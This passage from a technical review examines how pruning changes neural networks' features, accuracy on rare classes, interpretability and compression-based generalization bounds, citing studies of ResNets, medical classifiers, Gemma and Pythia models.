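| Pruned, reset to starting weights, retrained | 76.7% | 52.8% |
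| Random half deleted, then trained | 73.6% | 20.0% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by three points without restoring the lost codes. The network that was reset to its starting weights and retrained was almost as accurate as the dense one, but only about half of the dense network's codes were at the same neurons. Some codes had moved to other neurons, so this count understates how many survived. Even so, equal accuracy after retraining is weak evidence that two networks have the same features.

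### Losses that overall accuracy hides

Pruning can also make a network worse at particular kinds of input while its overall accuracy stays almost the same. Early evidence comes from Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*. They trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet at each level of pruning, gradually deleting the smallest weights during training. They then compared the accuracy of pruned and unpruned networks on each of the 1,000 classes, after allowing for the overall drop, and looked for test images whose most common label among the 30 networks changed with pruning.

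| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant change | Images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | | |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Removing half of the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but accuracy on 170 classes rose or fell significantly relative to the average. The losses were larger than the gains but affected fewer classes.

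The result for 30% pruning is less convincing. The test for each class had a 5% false-alarm rate, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would seem to change by chance, and only 68 did. Many of the images whose labels changed were probably close calls. Storing the weights with 16 bits each left accuracy almost unchanged, at 76.65%, yet it changed the usual label of 2,019 images, more than pruning 30% of the weights did. The much larger numbers at 70% and 90% pruning are harder to explain this way.

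The images on which pruning changed the network's answer were also hard for unpruned networks, which got 39.8% of them right, compared with 76.8% of all images. This is partly a result of how Hooker and colleagues selected them, because a small change to a network is more likely to change its answer when two labels score almost equally. They also asked 85 people to describe a sample of images. The participants judged that 20% of the images with changed answers had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, and that 59% showed several objects, compared with 40%. A pruned network that gets a badly labelled image "wrong" may have lost only a memorised label.

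Of the changed images, 44% required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. This difference is the better sign of lost features. Features that separate two kinds of crab help with only a few images in a thousand, so a network can lose them with almost no effect on overall accuracy.

In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (September 2026), Khalid, Saleem and colleagues tested whether pruning does the most damage to a network's ability to recognize rare medical conditions. They used chest X-rays with 20 labels and photographs of eight kinds of skin lesion. The most common X-ray label, "no finding", had 44,625 training examples, and the rarest condition had 88. They trained ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 networks and removed up to 95% of the weights.

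They compared four ways of pruning. Magnitude pruning and random deletion came after training, with no retraining. The other two, SNIP and GraSP, chose the weights before the network trained on the medical images. SNIP keeps the weights with the largest

$$\left|\,\theta_i \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i}\right| ,$$

which estimates how much the loss $\mathcal{L}$ would change if weight $\theta_i$ were zero. GraSP keeps the weights that best preserve the gradients needed for further learning. SNIP lost performance most gradually, while magnitude pruning held up well at first and then collapsed. However, the networks pruned with SNIP could adapt to the missing weights during training, so the better result may not come from the formula.

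With all four methods, performance on rarer conditions generally fell earlier and further than on common ones, whether the network was pruned after training or trained with fewer weights. Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network builds many overlapping features for common conditions and only a few for rare ones, so random or global pruning is more likely to remove something essential to a rare condition.

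Part of the pattern may come from how Khalid and colleagues measured performance. Average precision measures how well a network ranks images with a condition above images without it, and guessing gives a score roughly equal to the share of images with that condition. "No finding" applies to 38% of the test X-rays, and the rarest label to 0.3%. If a network scored 0.8 on "no finding" and then fell to guessing, it would still score 0.38, a loss of about half. On the rarest label, it would lose nearly all of its score. The relative losses at 95% pruning therefore exaggerate the difference between common and rare labels, at least for methods that leave the network close to guessing. They also recorded when each label first lost 20% of its score, which should reduce this problem. But with only 55 test images for the rarest label, chance variation could produce an early drop.

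The study also shows that activation density doesn't indicate whether a pruned network still has useful features. In one late layer of the ResNet-50 trained on X-rays, the share of activations close to zero fell from 58.4% to 3.4% after magnitude pruning removed 95% of the weights. The activations had become much denser, but the network had nearly stopped working, and small changes to the activations had almost no effect on its output. Most neurons were probably producing a similar value for every image. In DenseNet-121, the share of near-zero activations rose from 14.9% to 27.8%.

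### Which features survive in language models

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) looked for features that small language models lose when pruned. They pruned Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B without retraining them, then trained one sparse autoencoder on the original model's activations and another on the pruned model's. A feature "survived" if its direction in the first autoencoder and a direction in the second were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

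Rarely active features survived far more often than frequently active ones. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. With Wanda, the shares were 85.2% and 35.1%. Borobia and colleagues propose that frequent features depend on weights shared with many other features, so pruning is more likely to disturb them.

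Wanda also preserved more features overall. At 30% pruning, 66.9% of Gemma 3's features survived under Wanda and 52.1% under magnitude pruning. But Gemma 3 predicted text worse after Wanda than after magnitude pruning. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain, was 64 before pruning, 333 after magnitude pruning and 822 after Wanda.

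The better survival of rare features and the medical study's finding that performance on rare conditions suffered most could both be correct. The medical study measured performance, while the other study measured the similarity of feature directions. Recognising a rare example also does not require a rarely active feature. A network might recognise a rare hernia from an unusual combination of edges and grey tones that it also detects in thousands of healthy chests. If pruning damages those common features, the network may still have enough other evidence for common diagnoses but not for the hernia. A rarely active feature, meanwhile, might respond to a fragment of a word and have little influence on any prediction.

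The dictionaries' starting weights give another reason to doubt that rare features survive pruning better. In Borobia and colleagues' tests, two dictionaries trained on the unpruned Gemma 3 from different random seeds matched on only 2.7% of their features, yet the dictionaries for the original and the 30% pruned model matched on 52.1%. Pruning should not make dictionaries more alike, so the ones for the original and pruned models almost certainly started from the same random weights. Borobia and colleagues do not state this outright, but they say that they used "seed 0" as the reference for these comparisons.

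Shared initialization alone could explain why rare features match better than frequent ones. In these autoencoders, each token updates only the directions that are active for it, so frequently active directions receive many more updates, and those updates differ between the original and the pruned model. Rarely active directions may match because they have moved little from their shared starting point.

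This explanation is an inference, and some evidence counts against it. Training used at least 41 million tokens, counting repeats, so even a direction active on one token in 10,000 would have been updated about 4,000 times. Borobia and colleagues also regularly restarted directions that had stopped being active.

Studies with different seeds suggest the opposite of their result. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that did not reappear under another seed were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for features that reappeared reliably. Paulo and Belrose also found that the least active features had no counterparts under other seeds, although the relationship was not steady and some fairly active features also lacked counterparts. A different study found matches between dictionaries from neighbouring layers, which Paulo and Belrose attribute partly to a shared seed.

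Borobia and colleagues' baseline is the match between dictionaries trained with different seeds, which averaged 2.8% over all their tests. They take the much higher match after pruning as proof that they are measuring real effects of pruning. Pruning does have an effect, since fewer features matched as they removed more weights. But a better baseline would compare two dictionaries trained with the same seed on the same unpruned model, using different text. If the rarest features also matched best in that comparison, pruning could not be the reason for that pattern.

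### Do surviving features matter more?

Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the surviving features were more important to the output. They took the 100 features that matched best and the 100 that matched worst, removed each one, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the unpruned Gemma 3, the average change was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched. In all three models, before and after pruning, the two groups differed by at most 1.2%. They conclude that a feature's survival does not predict its importance.

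The test may not have been sensitive enough to show a difference. It removed each feature by replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction minus that feature. In the unpruned Gemma 3, the reconstruction missed 37% of the variation in the activations, and this error alone would change the predictions. A typical feature was active on only about 0.7% of tokens, or about two in each 256-token text, so removing it would usually add little to the change. The nearly equal numbers may therefore mostly reflect the reconstruction error that both groups shared. Comparing each result with the full reconstruction instead of the original activations would isolate the feature's effect, but the protocol does not include this step, so it remains unclear whether surviving features matter more.

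### Using one dictionary for both models

One way to avoid the problem of seeds is to train a single dictionary on the original model and use it for the pruned one too. In August 2026, Gupte and colleagues did this for four language models at 50% pruning, using ready-made autoencoders. The table shows their results for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B. Higher is better in every row.

| Test of the dictionary | Original | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
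|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed activations preserve the model's predictions | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| Removing chosen features removes an unwanted association, such as gender with profession | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| Removing a concept's features affects that concept and not others | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

Magnitude pruning lowered the first score by 2%, the second by 57% and the third by 79%. The first score averages over all features, so a dictionary can reconstruct the activations well even when many individual features no longer do what they did before pruning.

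In an even more extreme case, Borobia and colleagues found that Wanda at 50% pruning raised the perplexity of Gemma 3 from 64 to about 34,000, so the model had essentially stopped working. A ready-made dictionary still reconstructed 97.6% of the variation in its activations. Borobia and colleagues take this as a sign that such dictionaries remain usable, but it seems to show mainly that we can't use good reconstruction to tell a working model from a broken one.

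Perturbation energy explains why magnitude pruning did the most damage in the table, but not the rest of the ranking. In theory SparseGPT should have done best, but Wanda did slightly better. The middle layers were also damaged the most overall, although pruning changed their own outputs the least. Gupte and colleagues suspect that damage from earlier layers accumulates there. When they pruned early layers less and later layers more, keeping the average at 50%, perplexity after Wanda fell from 212 to 148, so how well a network tolerates pruning depends on where weights are removed as well as how many.

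If pruning slightly rotates a feature's direction, a fixed dictionary may miss the feature even though the model still computes and uses it. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reports that pruning the dictionary itself can make it work as well as one trained on the pruned model, which suggests that the old directions are often still close to the right ones. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, used a fixed dictionary to study quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Duan ran the original and compressed models on the same text and checked whether each feature was active at the same points in both. This is a more direct test than comparing the features' directions.

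Losing some features has no effect on the usual benchmarks. In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues studied small classifiers that use a language model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. They found that pruning disrupts the features these classifiers need, even though it can preserve performance on ordinary tasks. This is the same risk as with the cow detectors described earlier.

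### Are pruned networks easier to interpret?

Pruning made ResNet-50 neither easier nor harder to interpret in a test by Frankle and Bau, though the remaining neurons should have become easier to understand if pruning removed only clutter. They compared the regions of an image where a unit was most active with regions that people had labelled as, say, "sky" or "dog", and counted the unit as interpretable if the overlap was more than 5% of the combined area. Out of 2,048 units in the last layers, the number of interpretable ones stayed about the same until pruning began to reduce accuracy.

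After pruning had removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still recognised the same concept. So a little over half of the originally interpretable units recognised the same concept as before. But each round of retraining began from the same early weights, so these units may have learned their concepts again rather than kept them through pruning. A shared seed creates a similar problem.

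Von Rad and Seuffert used a different score, which is high when the images that strongly activate a unit look alike. They found almost no correlation (0.092) between this score and the share of weights removed. Networks pruned but not retrained also scored highly, although some were only 0.1% accurate, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. They point out that a network that mainly distinguishes colours could have very predictable units and still be almost useless as a classifier. Interpretable units are therefore not evidence that a pruned network has kept the features its task requires.

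Suwal and colleagues found that only moderate pruning improved saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences a network's answer. They used the lottery ticket procedure on a ResNet-18 trained to recognise ten kinds of object. Removing 10% to 20% of the weights concentrated the maps on fewer pixels, but the maps became noisier again at 50% and above.

Suwal and colleagues also extracted the visual concepts that the network used to recognise parachutes. In the dense network, the main concept was a brightly coloured canopy against a clear sky. From 30% pruning onwards, the concepts increasingly mixed parachutes with unrelated textures, and backgrounds played a larger part. At 70%, most concepts were mixed or irrelevant, but overall accuracy had fallen only from 84.15% to 83.99%. This would be expected if a smaller network learned a different solution with the same accuracy. However,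 they judged the concepts by eye and looked at only one class.

### Why accuracy eventually collapses

At some level of pruning, accuracy falls sharply. The workshop paper *The feature-space alignment hypothesis for neural network sparsity* (Kong, Adler and Shavit, 2026) studied this point in small networks whose features could be read from the weights. With magnitude pruning, accuracy collapsed at about the point where the features began to differ strongly from those of the dense network.

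They then built sparse networks by searching for any weights that would reproduce the dense network's features, even if those weights didn't resemble the originals. With the same amount of retraining, these networks performed well on both logic and image tasks at sparsity levels where magnitude pruning had failed. The method requires knowing the features in advance, which is not yet possible for most networks, but it shows that magnitude pruning can fail long before a network has too few weights to represent its features. A network that one method can prune only slightly may therefore still have a much sparser equivalent that the method cannot find.

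## Compressibility as a measure of complexity

Magnitude pruning can fail to find a much sparser equivalent of a network, so the share of weights it removes is only a rough guide to how complicated the network's solution is. Learning theorists use a more general measure, the number of bits needed to describe the network by any method. They can prove that a network with a short enough description has an error rate on new data only slightly higher than its error rate in training.

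### Why a short description limits overfitting

Suppose two people agree on a code for networks before either of them sees any training data. The code gives each network its own string of zeros and ones, and no string is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where a string ends. One of them then trains a network on $n$ examples and finds that its string has $b$ bits. If the training examples and the new data are independent draws from the same distribution, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

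$$\text{error on new data} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The proof starts with a single network chosen before the data is seen. Its training error is an average over $n$ independent examples, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$.

Training picks the network after seeing the data, and among enough candidates, some will fit the examples by luck, so the proof has to cover every network in the code at once. It allows each network a chance of $\delta \cdot 2^{-b}$ of being misleading, where $b$ is the length of that network's string. A sequence of fair coin flips begins with a given string of $b$ bits with probability $2^{-b}$, and it can begin with only one string in the code. The probabilities $2^{-b}$ therefore sum to at most 1, and the chances of being misleading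 sum to at most $\delta$. Setting $e^{-2nt^2} = \delta \cdot 2^{-b}$ and solving for $t$ gives the square root in the bound.

With $n = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a description of 10,000 bits gives a square root of about 0.26. A network with 3% training error would then have at most 29% error on new data. A million weights stored at 32 bits each give a square root of about 15. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1 anyway. The square root falls below 1 only when the description is shorter than about 144,000 bits, or just under three bits per training example.

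The code has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise someone could train a network and then assign it the string "0". Any choice made after seeing the data, such as which weights to prune, therefore adds to $b$.

The bound is stronger for a network that makes no training errors. A network with true error $\epsilon$ labels all $n$ examples correctly with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\epsilon n}$. The same argument then gives

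$$\text{error on new data} \;\le\; \frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

or about 0.14 for the description of 10,000 bits. Mingard and colleagues compared a bound of this kind with learners of seven-bit functions, capping how complex the learned function could be. Once the cap was above the complexity of the true rule, the error of a learner that picked at random among the fitting functions rose in proportion to the cap, as the bound would suggest. The error of their standard network hardly changed, because it kept choosing simple functions when the cap allowed complex ones. So a network may have a short description even if its architecture could express far more complicated functions.

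These bounds are interesting because they might explain why networks with more weights than training examples generalise at all. They aren't needed to estimate a network's error, since testing one finished network on 10,000 held-out examples gives a margin of about 0.012 from the same inequality, with $b = 0$.

### Bounds for image classifiers

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) started from the observation that trained networks tolerate noise. They showed that this tolerance implies that a simpler network with nearly the same performance exists, and they bounded that network's error. The bound was still vacuous, even for handwritten digits.

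Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, measured the compressed size of neural networks. They pruned all but 1.5% of the 431,000 weights in a digit classifier and stored each remaining weight in 4 bits. These values take up only about 3.2 of the compressed file's 8.1 kibibytes (units of 1,024 bytes), so most of the file must record which weights were kept. The share of weights removed therefore overstates how much pruning shortens the network's description.

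The digit classifier also worked almost as well with a little random noise added to its surviving weights. Its description therefore doesn't need to specify those weights exactly, and allowing for this cut the effective size to 6.2 KiB. A tighter version of the bound guaranteed an error below 46% on new digits at 95% confidence. For ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, an effective size of 350 KiB guaranteed an error below 96.5%. That guarantee was barely informative, since guessing would give an error of 99.9% and the pruned network's measured error was about 40%.

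Conversely, Zhou and colleagues proved that if a training procedure tends to produce networks that do much better on their training examples than on new ones, those networks must carry information about the training examples and can't all have short descriptions. To test this, they trained image classifiers on data with different shares of random labels, then pruned them. Every network could lose half its weights with essentially no loss of training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. With further pruning, accuracy fell faster in networks trained on a larger share of random labels. High training accuracy after pruning is therefore some evidence against memorisation only when much more than half the weights have been removed.

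Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, shortened the descriptions further by restricting what training could change. They wrote the weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pw,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point, $P$ is a fixed random matrix and $w$ is a much shorter list of numbers. Anyone can regenerate $\theta_0$ and $P$ from a seed, so the description only needs $w$, which they rounded to a few learned values. Almost none of the weights in such a network are zero, so a network can have a very short description without being sparse.

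For handwritten digits, this reduced the description to 0.38 kilobytes and the guaranteed maximum error to 11.6%. The maximum was 58.2% for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 93.5% for ImageNet. When the CIFAR-10 network started from weights already trained on ImageNet, its maximum fell to 35.1%, because the description only had to cover the change from those weights.

Lotfi and colleagues then removed structure from the CIFAR-10 data to see whether the descriptions would get longer. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, normally had a shorter description than a plain network with the same number of weights. Shuffling the pixels removed that advantage. With shuffled labels, the networks that fitted the data needed descriptions longer than the data itself, and the bound was 100% at every setting. Many networks in earlier sections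 had sparse activations or redundant neurons even when trained on random labels, so description length distinguishes memorising from learning much better than those measures do.

A tight bound can still be a poor explanation. Lotfi and colleagues lowered the CIFAR-10 error bound to 16.6% by training a network on part of the data and describing only how it changed on the rest. They point out that it needed almost no change, so the result amounted to testing a finished network on held-out data. *Position: Many Generalization Measures for Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2025) objects to the other bounds too. When compression raises the training error considerably, the bound may reflect the compression method more than the original network. The measured complexity also stayed almost flat as the training set grew, as we would expect if the network had found one fixed rule. The bound therefore improves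 with more data mainly because $n$ is in the denominator.

### Bounds for language models

The words of a document depend on each other, so they are not independent examples. One can treat whole documents as the examples instead, but *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. A useful generalization bound then requires compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely degrades its performance.

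Finzi and colleagues therefore work with single tokens, building on a method from 2024. They keep each training context fixed and consider the model's average loss if the next token were drawn again. For a model with $N$ weights stored at $q$ bits each, trained on $D$ tokens with a vocabulary of $V$, their bound is

$$\text{loss on redrawn tokens} \;\le\; \text{training loss} + C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{quantisation gap}, \qquad C \approx \frac{N}{D}\,q\ln 2 .$$

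$C$ is the length of the description per training token, $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies between tokens, and the quantisation gap is the loss added by storing the weights coarsely. When the loss varies little between tokens, the gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data shrinks in proportion to $C$ instead of $\sqrt{C}$, which makes it much smaller when $C$ is small.

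In a typical case, with 20 training tokens per weight, 3 bits per weight and 50,000 possible tokens, the added terms come to about 1.8 nats (a nat, the usual unit of loss, is about 1.44 bits). A training loss of 2 nats then guarantees a loss of at most 3.8 nats on new tokens, compared with 11 for random guessing. These losses correspond to a perplexity of about 7 in training and at most 45 under the guarantee. The guarantee applies only to new tokens that follow contexts from the training text, so it doesn't cover new documents.

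For the strongest bounds so far, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe how a model was trained instead of describing its weights. A "teacher" model learns from real text, and a "student" model learns only from text that it generates itself. At each step the student uses random numbers from a known seed to generate many candidate batches. The teacher accepts one, by a rule that makes the accepted batches look like the teacher's own writing. To rebuild the student, someone needs only the seed and the number of the accepted batch at each step. When the two models nearly agree, an early candidate will usually do, and the number is short. It takes roughly

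$$\text{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t)$$

bits, a standard measure of how far the teacher's distribution $Q_t$ is from the student's distribution $P_t$ at step $t$.

The total doesn't depend on the number of weights or the randomness of the text. With 20 training tokens per weight, it came to about one bit per weight, and less for larger models. Qiu and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss. On web text split into characters, the guaranteed loss of models trained on 2 billion tokens fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. With 20 tokens per weight, the guaranteed loss of the largest of these models was 0.26 nats above its training loss. Part of the improvement over 1.8 nats comes from the task, because the text had only 96 possible characters, which made $\ln V$ 4.6 instead of 11. But on ordinary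 tokens, with models of up to a billion weights, their bound was also tighter than the one 4-bit storage would give if it didn't raise the loss.

Nobody could send a large model this way in practice, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the disagreement between the two models. But the bound only requires that the code exists, so Qiu and colleagues calculated its length without running the search. The same calculation showed that when a model trains repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss keeps falling, but the description grows fast enough to make the bound worse after about one pass.

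A short description of this kind is weak evidence that a network can be pruned. The clearest example is an untrained network, which is completely described by its architecture and a random seed but may have no weights that can be deleted without changing its output.

### Which network the guarantee covers

| Bound | Data | Guarantee | Network it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Digits; ImageNet | Error below 46%; below 96.5% | Pruned and quantised, with noise added to the weights |
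| Lotfi and colleagues | Digits; CIFAR-10; ImageNet | Error below 11.6%; 58.2%; 93.5% | Trained through a short list of numbers, then quantised |
| Finzi and colleagues | Web text and other sources | About 1.8 nats above training loss in a typical case | Quantised, with slightly smoothed predictions |
| Qiu and colleagues | Web text, by character | 0.26 nats above training loss | The student, with slightly smoothed predictions |

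None of these guarantees covers the network people would normally train and use. Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether one can relate an uncompressed network's error to that of its compressed version. They also don't claim that a network must be compressible to generalise.

One can extend a compressed network's error guarantee to the original network by measuring how often the two disagree. If a compressed classifier is guaranteed an error below 30%, and the original gives a different answer on 5% of pictures, the original's error is below 35%. Measuring disagreement requires only fresh, unlabelled pictures. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) also derives bounds from surrogates, simpler stand-ins whose error one can certify.

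*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) states a theorem that bounds a language model's loss using a surrogate, which draws on a pool of $P$ concepts out of $m$. The bound adds the surrogate's loss, the measured difference in loss between the two models and a complexity term that depends on $P\ln(em/P)$. Choosing 1,000 concepts out of 100,000 would take about 8,100 bits, however many weights the model has. But the allowance for error in the measured difference has no complexity term, so it seems to require examples not used in training. One could measure the original model's loss directly on those examples, so the theorem is more useful as a possible explanation of why the model generalises than as a guarantee.

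### When many weight settings work equally well

The bounds above rely on particular compression methods, and a better method could always produce a shorter description. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) look for the description length that an ideal method would need.

The minimum description length principle judges a model by how briefly it lets someone transmit the data. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a network and then the data, using shorter strings for data to which the network assigns higher probability. The sender has to round the weights, and finer rounding makes the first part longer but improves the predictions, which slightly shortens the code for each example. With $n$ examples, the total is shortest when rounding adds about $1/n$ to the loss per example, so more data justifies more precise weights.

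The length of the first part depends on how many weight settings are good enough. If one setting in 1,024 has a loss within the tolerance, it takes about 10 bits to pick out one that does. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\epsilon$, a theorem from singular learning theory, the mathematical theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions, gives

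$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, $m$ is its multiplicity and $c$ is a constant. Setting $\epsilon$ to about $1/n$ and taking the logarithm gives the redundancy, which is the number of extra bits compared with a sender who already knows the true distribution:

$$R_n = \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{a bounded term}.$$

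If every one of $d$ weights matters separately, then $\lambda = d/2$. With 50,000 examples, each weight would take about 7.8 bits, and a million weights would take far more bits than the basic bound allows. In a neural network, many changes to the weights don't affect the output, so $\lambda$ can be much smaller.

Two simple losses show the difference. Let $x$ and $y$ be weights between −1 and 1, so the possible settings fill a square of area 4.

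| Loss | Area where the loss is at most $\epsilon$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Bits at $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ | Bits at $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2 + y^2$ | $\pi\epsilon$ | 1 | 1 | 13.6 | 20.3 |
| $x^2y^2$ | $4\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\left(1 + \tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\epsilon\right)$ | 1/2 | 2 | 4.2 | 7.0 |

The first loss is zero at a single point, so the settings within tolerance form a small disc. The second is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the settings within tolerance form a cross that reaches the edges of the square. Making the tolerance a hundred times stricter adds 6.6 bits for the disc but only 2.8 for the cross. Counting weights would miss this difference, because both losses have two weights.

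A small $\lambda$ doesn't guarantee that weights can be pruned. The loss $(x+y-1)^2$ also has $\lambda = 1/2$, because it is zero along a line. But at $x = y = 0.5$, setting $x$ to zero raises the loss from 0 to 0.25 unless $y$ moves to 1. Similarly, removing a redundant neuron can raise the loss unless the remaining weights change to compensate.

This code gives short strings to solutions that take up a lot of weight space, which may often be the simple ones. When Mingard and colleagues drew random weights for networks computing seven-bit functions, a function's probability fell roughly exponentially with its complexity. Even in networks where they weakened this bias toward simple functions, they estimated that the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function.

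The redundancy formula assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly and that the examples are independent. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language, although one can treat separate chunks of training text as roughly independent.

### Compressing the Pythia models

For a trained network, the relevant quantity is the local learning coefficient, which describes the volume of good settings around that network's own weights. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large transformer. Urdshals and colleagues estimate it by letting the weights $w$ wander at random near the trained weights $w^*$ and recording how much the loss rises on average:

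$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right).$$

Here $L_n$ is the average loss on the data. The random process favours weights with low loss, with a strength set by $\beta$, and pulls the weights back towards $w^*$. For the loss $x^2 + y^2$, if the pull is weak and the weights can move far enough from $w^*$, the loss rises by $1/(n\beta)$ on average, so the estimate is 1, the correct value.

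They argue informally that a network with a larger coefficient should need finer rounding, because its region of good settings is smaller. They tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. The models they studied had 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, and the checkpoints ran from step 2,000 to step 90,000. For most methods, they measured how much compression it took to raise the loss by 0.5.

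| Compression method | Result as the estimated coefficient rises |
|---|---|
| Quantisation, with the range of values chosen to minimise the loss | Models need more distinct values, along a straight line for many checkpoints |
| Quantisation, with the range set by the largest weight | Models need more distinct values, but a straight line fits less well |
| Factorisation, which replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones | Models mostly need more parameters, but the trend flattens late in training for the largest model |
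| Noise in proportion to each weight | Models mostly tolerate less noise |
| Equally large noise on all weights | No simple pattern |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Loss curves too irregular for a comparison |

In the first row, the line accounted for at least 98% of the variation. But Urdshals and colleagues left some checkpoints out of the fits, so this figure applies only to the part of training where the relationship was linear. In the smallest models, factorisation hardly changed the total number of parameters, because most of them were in the matrices that translate between tokens and vectors, which the method did not change.

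The estimated coefficient also rose steadily during training in all but the smallest models. The number of distinct values a model needed followed a similar curve when plotted against the training step instead of the coefficient. Any quantity that grows during training might therefore correlate with compressibility almost as well. A stronger test would compare models at the same training step but with different coefficients.

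The theory also doesn't explain the size of the effect. For a loss tolerance $\epsilon$, the informal argument gives

$$\text{bits per weight} \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

The estimated coefficients were in the hundreds, for models with millions or billions of weights. At a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives less than a thousandth of a bit per weight, so terms it leaves out must account for nearly all the bits the models need. The formula also implies a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of distinct values, but the plotted lines are for the number of values itself. The two are hard to tell apart over a narrow range. Urdshals and colleagues describe the estimates as unrealistic for large networks and sensitive to settings such as $\beta$, so they compare checkpoints only within one model.

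In the experiments, a Pythia model became harder to compress by several methods as it trained, which fits the idea that its weights hold more and more information about the data. The evidence is weakest for pruning, because removing attention heads gave no usable comparison and the researchers didn't test removing individual weights.

### Short descriptions and shortcuts

Urdshals and colleagues suggest that a good measure of complexity could help predict how a network will behave on unfamiliar data, because it could show whether the network has memorised its training data or found a general solution. A shortcut that works throughout the training distribution also counts as a general solution in this sense.

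Suppose that every cow in 50,000 training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. As in the earlier illustration, the background rule is 100 bits long and the shape rule is 1,100 bits long. Neither rule makes any training errors, so the stronger form of the bound applies to both. With 95% confidence, it guarantees an error below 0.14% for the background rule and below 1.5% for the shape rule. Both guarantees are correct for new pictures from the same distribution. The background rule's guarantee is about ten times tighter, even though that rule mislabels every camel on grass.

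The local learning coefficient has the same limitation, because it depends on the loss over the training distribution. If the background always predicts the correct label in training, a network that relies on the background can have many different weights in its animal detectors without a higher loss, as long as its output still follows the background. This increases the volume of low-loss weight settings and lowers the coefficient. A low coefficient could therefore mean that the network has found a simple rule for recognising animals, or that it ignores them.

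## When sparser networks generalise better, and when worse

In experiments, sparser networks sometimes do better on new data and sometimes worse, even on tasks with no shortcut to learn. The bounds in the last section give a reason to expect them to do better, since the bounds are tighter for networks with shorter descriptions and deleting weights is one way to shorten a description. The evidence that sparser networks generalise better comes largely from grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and generalises only much later.

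### A few neurons take over

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) studied grokking on the parity task that Leon later used. Each input has 40 bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them, which is their parity in this notation. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons was trained on 1,000 examples. It soon labelled all of them correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. Much later, with weight decay still shrinking the weights, its test accuracy jumped to 100%.

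Merrill and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons that gave the same answer as the full network on every input they checked. They deleted neurons one by one, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights. This set shrank by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumped, ending at six neurons in three of the five runs and eight in the other two.

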